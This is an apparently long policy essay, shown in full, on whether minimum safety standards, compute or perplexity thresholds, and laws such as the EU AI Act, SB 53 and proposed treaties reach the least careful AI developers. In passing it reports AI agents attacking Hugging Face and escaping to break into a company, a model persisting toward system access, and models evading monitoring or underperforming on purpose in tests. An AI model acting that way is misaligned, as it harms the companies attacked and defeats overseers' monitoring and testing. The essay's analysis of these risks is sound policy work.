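Most of the attackers in these figures are people using AI as a tool. A criminal who wants money has a reason to move on when one company is well protected, and may fear arrest. An AI that needed access to one particular system would have neither reason to stop. Mythos 5 showed a mild form of this persistence in the July test, although it was pursuing a task that people had given it.

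Today's evidence also comes mostly from cases where defenders have better AI than attackers, because attackers who rely on open-weight models are currently six to seven months behind in cyber skills. If the misaligned system belonged to a leading developer, defenders might have the weaker AI, or might be relying on copies of the system they needed to stop.

Software is among the quickest things to repair, so slow progress there is a bad sign for defence against engineered diseases, although a biological attack also has more steps that defenders could interrupt. No software patch protects against persuasion. In July the protection was a maintainer who didn't give in to the fake accounts, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

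Cyber security can also tolerate failures that containment could not, because companies can restore their data and insurers pay for losses. If each of the roughly 1,400 flaws exploited in 2026 had independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been 13 per cent.

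## Would a universal minimum safety standard solve the problem?

Defenders can't count on containing a dangerous AI once a careless developer has built it. The usual proposal for preventing such carelessness is a minimum standard, a set of safety requirements that every developer above some threshold must meet. In theory, this standard removes most of the risk, provided it reaches the least careful developer.

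### The arithmetic of a floor

A minimum safety standard caps the risk from each developer. Suppose again that four developers have a risk of 1 per cent each and a fifth has 20 per cent. If the risks are independent, the total is 23.2 per cent. If a rule caps each developer's risk at 2 per cent, only the fifth has to change, and the total falls to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.98, or 5.9 per cent. The table shows what happens if developers respond badly to the rule or escape it.

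| What happens | Each careful developer | Careless developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1% | 20% | 23.2% |
| Everyone obeys a 2% cap | 1% | 2% | 5.9% |
| The careful four relax to the cap | 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| The careless one evades the cap 30% of the time | 1% | 7.4% on average | 11.0% |
| The rule misses the careless one and halves the others' risk | 0.5% | 20% | 21.6% |

The last row shows roughly what a campaign for better practice achieves if it persuades only the developers who were already willing. Average care improves, but total risk barely falls. The contrast would be greater if the failures overlapped completely, as in a weakest-link good. The cap would then lower the total from 20 to 2 per cent, while halving the careful developers' risk would not change it.

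A minimum standard also reduces the reward for carelessness. In the race model with a skill ceiling of 1, a team with a safety level of 0.5 beats one with a level of 0.9 in 82 per cent of races, and the total risk is 42.8 per cent. If a rule forces the careless team up to 0.8, that team wins 60 per cent of races and the total risk falls to 16 per cent. A company that would like to take more care but fears falling behind therefore has a reason to welcome the rule.

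Reducing evasion usually helps more than lowering the cap. With a 30 per cent chance of evasion, halving the cap from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the total risk from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent, while halving the chance of evasion lowers it to 8.5 per cent. If the stricter cap pushed the chance of evasion above about 34 per cent, the total would rise. But a rule that everyone obeys can still be too weak. A 10 per cent cap with no evasion leaves a total of 13.5 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for a 2 per cent cap with a 30 per cent chance of evasion.

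### Who has to comply?

Computing power is a convenient threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and regulators needn't judge what the model can do. But it is becoming a poor guide to danger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

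A lower threshold postpones the problem. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability threefold every year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and would then fall below the new threshold too. Falling costs also bring in more developers. If five developers obey the 2 per cent cap and a sixth, too small for the rule to cover, has a risk of 20 per cent, the total risk is 24.7 per cent, which is higher than it was with five developers and no rule.

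A capability threshold, like the ones in OpenAI's framework, tracks the danger more closely. But somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies, and a careless developer may test badly or not at all. A standard could address this by requiring a short standard test for every model above a low compute threshold, and the full set of precautions only for models that score highly on it.

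Rules can also apply to companies, such as those that spend more than a set sum on AI research. A rule like this covers models that a company uses only internally, and a company can't avoid it by splitting one big training run into several small ones. But it misses a small team that starts from another developer's open weights. A cautious regulator might cover any developer that meets one of these tests, and accept that some harmless projects will have to do the paperwork.

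OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that most developers, and open-source models about as capable as those available when it was published, should face minimal extra regulation. That is sensible for models that can't do much harm. But automatically raising the capability limit for this exemption as frontier models improve would be a mistake, because some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, however far ahead the frontier is.

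### What would they have to do?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk from those dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their model weights, regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and report serious incidents promptly.

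The test may come too late, because the developer may already be using the model for its own research. Anthropic's voluntary pause has the same limit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, but this still allows internal use. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a further proposal from Amodei that addresses internal use more directly. For a period after training a new model, a developer would not use internal models that could advance the frontier to build even stronger AI.

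Any power to order a halt also needs a rule for inconclusive tests, which are common. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that labs may have to slow down when they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). Under a rule like that, a developer with inconclusive tests has to wait. If the regulator has to prove danger instead, the developer can go ahead, and the minimum standard gives little protection against the least understood dangers.

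### How would anyone know whether they had complied?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) favours letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This works well when technology changes quickly. But a company that designs its own practices can design weak ones, so the arrangement sets a minimum standard only if somebody has the power to reject them.

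It is possible to check a developer from inside the company. In September, Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Voluntary access like this is good practice for a compulsory scheme, but the developers that volunteer are probably the ones that least need inspecting.

Large developers disagree about a Massachusetts bill that would go further. It would require them to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk every four months, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports. At the recent pace, the world's top model changes about twice in four months, so evaluators would also need to examine important models between scheduled assessments. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the least careful developer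 has a strong incentive to look for the least demanding firm. Amodei's version addresses this by having the government authorise and inspect any private evaluators.

Penalties have to be large enough to make up for the violations that inspectors miss. If a developer gains a billion dollars by skipping the requirements and inspectors catch 70 per cent of such cases, the fine must exceed about 1.4 billion dollars to make skipping unprofitable. If they catch 10 per cent, it must exceed 10 billion. Even a huge fine may not deter a company that expects to dominate the market, or to be bankrupt, before it has to pay. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop projects as well as fine developers.

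### Open-weight releases

Amodei wants governments to be able to reverse a release, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. The standard therefore has to apply in full before the weights are published. It also has to cover the version that a determined user could make by removing the model's refusals and perhaps giving it some extra training in dangerous skills.

This test is hard to meet. In the earlier example, an open-weight model with 200 malicious users carried an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe in a year. Reducing that to 2 per cent would require making each attempt about ten times less likely to succeed, without relying on safeguards that users could remove. The developer could leave the dangerous skills out of the model or delay its release until outside defences had improved. Where neither is possible, a strict cap would in effect ban publishing the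 weights of the most capable models, and its supporters should acknowledge this.

### Could developers agree on a limit to capability?

Nobody can directly measure the risk a developer poses, so some proposals limit what AI can do instead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

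*People must remain in control of the future* argues that cautious labs need shared rules so as not to be left behind. Its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title as the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but a careless developer could sign this version without changing anything.

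Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the yardstick. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed it about a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast amount of writing. If the model always gives a probability of one in eight to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Both numbers fall as the model gets better at predicting.

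Perplexity has some advantages over computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who prefers it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity reflects at least part of that progress, which a compute threshold misses.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

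A limit on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic did not run all the capability tests in the same way. But Mowshowitz also reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a cap set just below GPT-4's perplexity could have allowed the nearly three years of progress between their releases.

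Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be extremely capable.

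He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make AI with a given level of capability more dangerous. His employer might also have commercial reasons to prefer a different measure, but the scores support his first point whatever his motives.

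Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore slow progress by about half at most, with a margin of error from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The estimate may not apply to closed models, and developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

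Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers but harder to measure. A model that could evade monitoring might also be able to do badly on purpose when tested.

A limit on capability, however capability is measured, has another weakness as an answer to the least careful developer. It constrains the leaders first and doesn't affect a laggard until the laggard catches up. If the leaders went at half speed for a year while a developer six months behind kept its pace, the gap would close, and careful developers would lose the lead they needed to build defences. The limit makes sense if laggards have to obey it when they reach it, or if the leaders themselves pose most of the risk.

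### Can anyone cap a risk that nobody can measure?

A 2 per cent cap makes the arithmetic easy, but no regulator could tell a 2 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one. Experts' risk estimates differed by a factor of millions even for virus laboratories, which had decades of accident records. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in a call for research proposals that AI capability tests were not on track to play the role people expected of them in governance.

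A rule can lower a risk without measuring it, though. Building codes require fire doors, but inspectors don't calculate the chance that each building will burn down. An AI standard could require secure storage of model weights, monitoring of AI agents and outside tests. Nobody would know exactly how much safer the careless developer had become, but even halving its risk would lower the total a lot.

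A universal standard is worse if it requires the wrong things. Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and early rules could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. *Trust but Verify* describes the same dilemma, in which acting too soon may entrench bad policy and acting too late leaves people exposed. Regularly revising the rules makes early mistakes less harmful, but the revisions have to keep up with AI, and Amodei doubts that legislatures are that quick.

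### Who might gain or escape?

Careful developers can also treat the minimum as a target and relax to it. If they relax to the 2 per cent cap, the improvement shrinks by 3.7 points. If every developer relaxed to the cap, any cap above about 5.1 per cent would leave the total risk higher than having no rule. Regulators can reduce this danger by raising the minimum as good practice improves, and by making developers justify any safeguard they drop. The danger is also smaller if the developers' failures overlap, because a careful developer that relaxes then adds little to the total risk.

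Large companies may favour rules that hurt their smaller rivals. Compliance costs of 20 million dollars a year would take up 0.2 per cent of a 10-billion-dollar budget but 20 per cent of a 100-million-dollar one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish, however, expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. He says he hasn't seen other companies' figures.

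Exempting small developers would spare them the cost of testing, but it would defeat the standard's purpose if one of them could build something dangerous. A government could instead pay for their tests. If some new developers gave up, the total risk might fall, because every extra developer can add to it. The remaining companies would then have more power, which is a good reason not to let them write the rules.

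Developers might also move abroad. If the careless developer leaves for a country with no such rule, the total risk goes back to 23.2 per cent. Governments can respond by applying the standard to everyone who sells in their market, as they do with cars and medicines. This works on a company that needs those customers, but does little about one that gives its model weights away or uses its AI only internally.

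Companies could try to agree on a minimum standard themselves, but competition law complicates this because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever the motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. This might avoid a formal agreement, but it would also leave each lab free to abandon the limits. Agreeing to run the same safety tests probably raises fewer legal problems than agreeing to stop at the same level of capability. A standard set by law largely avoids the difficulty, because companies can comply without making agreements with their competitors.

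## Do the rules now in force reach the least careful developers?

The rules now in force only partly reach the least careful developers. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act is the one law on catastrophic AI risk that can clearly reach the lagging and open-weight developers with low safety grades, and its regulators have only just begun to use it. American state laws deliberately leave out most of those developers. Almost all the rules require developers to disclose what they do about the danger, but few set a level of safety that developers must meet.

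### Europe's law

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, lists four such duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that about eighteen models were above 10²⁵ operations, but only three were above 10²⁶, the threshold California and New York use.

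A foreign developer has these duties if it offers its model in the EU. Publishing the weights removes some of the Act's lighter duties but not these four, so a Chinese company that offers a large enough open-weight model there has the same four duties as OpenAI.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies that signed all of it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer is on the list, and neither is Meta, which complained that the code was too restrictive, according to TechInformed. Companies that didn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. The AI Office therefore has to judge their methods case by case, which is more work than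 checking a signatory against the code.

The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, explains that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or 15 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum fine is 300 million euros. If regulators caught 70 per cent of violations, that fine would deter shortcuts worth up to 210 million euros.

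So far the Office has mainly asked questions. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing power a developer has used. Verification matters most for a careless developer, which has a reason to report a figure just below the threshold.

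The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Office's model evaluation unit at 36 staff, or about two for each of the eighteen models above the threshold. The EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the summer, as the MEP Brando Benifei complained in an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

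Like other rules tied to a market, the Act may not reach a model that a company uses only for its own research. An order to withdraw a model does little once people have downloaded the weights, and a fine may not deter a developer with no European staff, assets or paying customers.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year.

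Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Europe's law may not cover those internal risks. Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold only have to provide a basic report on each model and report serious incidents promptly, and the law's fines don't apply to them.

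Even for large developers, the fine is at most 1 million dollars per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. The maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to be fined. If the state caught 70 per cent of violations, the fine would deter only shortcuts worth less than 700,000 dollars.

Because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, a company breaks the law if it falls short of ambitious promises but not if it makes modest ones and keeps them. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented the retreat from pause pledges described earlier.

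*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the computing threshold, but the law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Most other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. An AI that escapes and breaks into a company without hurting anyone can fall below all of these limits, even though regulators need to know about such warning signs.

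New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, ended up with the same size thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and is the only one of the three states to require independent evaluation. California and New York both considered that requirement and dropped it.

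SB 53 deliberately exempts laggards to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but it acknowledges that their models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. CSIS notes that an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if such developers became dangerous, but legislators removed that requirement. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions. It has good reason to recommend a change, because the lag behind the frontier has become so short and many of this year's Claude models fell below the computing threshold.

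Supporters of these laws see disclosure as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* expects SB 53 to produce evidence for later policy. But most of this evidence will come from large companies that already publish a lot, and very little from the developers outsiders know least about.

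### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. A presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. Including xAI is useful, given its low safety grade, but a company can leave a voluntary scheme.

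In June, the US government used an export control to bar everyone but US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos. Controls like these work on a closed model run by an American company, but not on a Chinese company's published weights.

A federal law could extend the states' rules or replace them with weaker ones. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft published in June, borrows much from the state laws but would override state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require an independent third party to assess models, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. If Congress adopted California's thresholds and barred states from lowering them, small and lagging developers would stay exempt for at least those three years.

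China regulates its own developers, but mostly for dangers other than catastrophe. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order them to suspend a service. The assessments deal largely with content, such as political subversion and discrimination, and the measures exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer can therefore comply with the measures while publishing weights that help foreign hackers. A government-backed safety framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of open models, but it is guidance without penalties.

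### Promises

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which cover some developers that the American laws don't. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Twenty companies eventually signed, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI.

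On paper this is stricter than any American law, but each company sets its own limits and nobody can punish a breach. A tracker cited by CSIS graded Anthropic B− for keeping the commitments and the other leading companies C or lower. The frameworks were due by February 2025, but in the summer of 2026 Z.ai still had no framework and Mistral had no complete one. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar but looser promises through an industry alliance.

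The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the newest agreement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies as signatories. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The extra governments may have signed later, since the call remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

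Developers that signed the call promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. They also promised to be able to shut down models, even during training and internal use, but only those "within their control", which excludes downloaded copies. They only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models. The most demanding promise is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little where no authority has set one. The call contains no shared limit on risk and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

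### Who is missing?

The table lists the developers in order of their safety grades from the summer, followed by Moonshot, which has no grade. The SB 53 column relies on rough estimates of revenue and computing power, because few developers disclose both. A dash means the company has not signed.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | Meets SB 53's thresholds? | Seoul commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
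| Anthropic | Signed | Probably | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Yes | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Probably | Signed | – |
| Meta | – | Probably | Signed | – |
| Z.ai | – | Probably not | Signed | – |
| Alibaba | – | Unclear | – | – |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | Signed | – |
| DeepSeek | – | Probably not | – | – |
| Mistral | Signed | Probably not | Signed | Signed |
| Moonshot | – | Probably not | – | – |

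The largest gap in the rules is their coverage of Chinese open-weight developers. Moonshot released the world's best open-weight model in November, but neither it nor DeepSeek has signed any of the three agreements, and both probably fall below California's thresholds. The EU's AI Act is therefore the only law listed here that could require them to reduce catastrophic risk.

The agreements a developer has signed are a poor guide to how careful it is. Mistral has signed all three but has the lowest safety grade, while Meta has signed only one and ranks fourth. The rules cover xAI better than its grade might suggest, because California's law applies to it and it has signed the part of the European code on catastrophic risk.

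None of these rules does much about a small team that downloads an open model and trains it further. The EU requires only limited transparency from such teams, and California's law would normally not cover them because they are too small. The rules for developers also don't bind someone who removes a model's refusals at home, though ordinary criminal law applies if that person then commits a crime.

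### Disclosure or a level of safety?

Legislators have repeatedly considered requiring a level of safety and then dropped the requirement. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to take precautions before training a model and to be able to shut it down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its successor, SB 53, as "much narrower". An early version of New York's law would have banned the release of models that posed too much risk, but legislators removed the ban.

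As a result, none of the three state laws directly bans the release of a model for being too dangerous. A company that ignores its own framework may break the law, but the company writes that framework. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, as it did in April, and that a less cautious company might have released the model.

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum level of safety. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as report them, and the AI Office can order them to do more. But the Act doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so the standard will depend on what the Office demands. If the Office accepts whatever developers offer, the Act will work much like a disclosure rule.

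In December, after this year's incidents, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed going further with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Such limits would constrain developers, but only those that California can regulate.

### Proposals to cover everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would cover nearly everyone. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would have stopped all eighteen models that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁵ operations.

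To verify this, the coalition would track AI chips and inspect how their owners used them. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would pressure countries that refused or cheated, first with measures such as sanctions and, if nothing else worked, with sabotage or military attack.

The draft deals with the least careful developer by stopping careful ones too. That makes sense if, as MIRI believes, nobody can yet build a superintelligence safely, but it gives up a great deal if careful developers can. Like other computing thresholds, the draft's limits let more capable models through as training methods improve, so it also restricts research into better methods. That research is much harder to check than a building full of chips. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet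 exist.

Current diplomacy is far less ambitious, and none of its proposals binds developers yet. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Two months earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France, which then hosted the Paris Call, did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board.

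### What nuclear safeguards achieved

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a rule can reach nearly every state. About 190 states have joined since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four built nuclear weapons. The treaty covers about 98 per cent of the world's countries, but not these four, which were among those that most wanted the bomb. An AI treaty would probably have the same gap, since a developer that plans to take large risks has the most to gain by staying out.

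Joining does not guarantee compliance either. Iraq was a member and was inspected regularly while it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, and inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the sites a country has declared, but states can choose whether to accept it.

The treaty still probably made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991. Alliances and cost also restrained countries, so the treaty wasn't the only reason. But even incomplete coverage was worth having, because one more nuclear state makes a catastrophe more likely without making it certain. Incomplete coverage of AI developers would be worth having for the same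 reason if each developer outside the rules adds a moderate risk. But if any developer that built a superintelligence would lose control of it, as MIRI expects, four holdouts could be enough to defeat the agreement.

Inspectors of AI training could copy some of these methods because advanced chips, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, hard to make and fairly easy to count. The methods wouldn't work for published model weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost.

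The nuclear treaty also offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for inspections. An AI agreement could similarly offer advanced chips or access to the best models to those who accept its safety rules. That might win over a lagging developer that is short of computing power, but not one that can get enough chips elsewhere.
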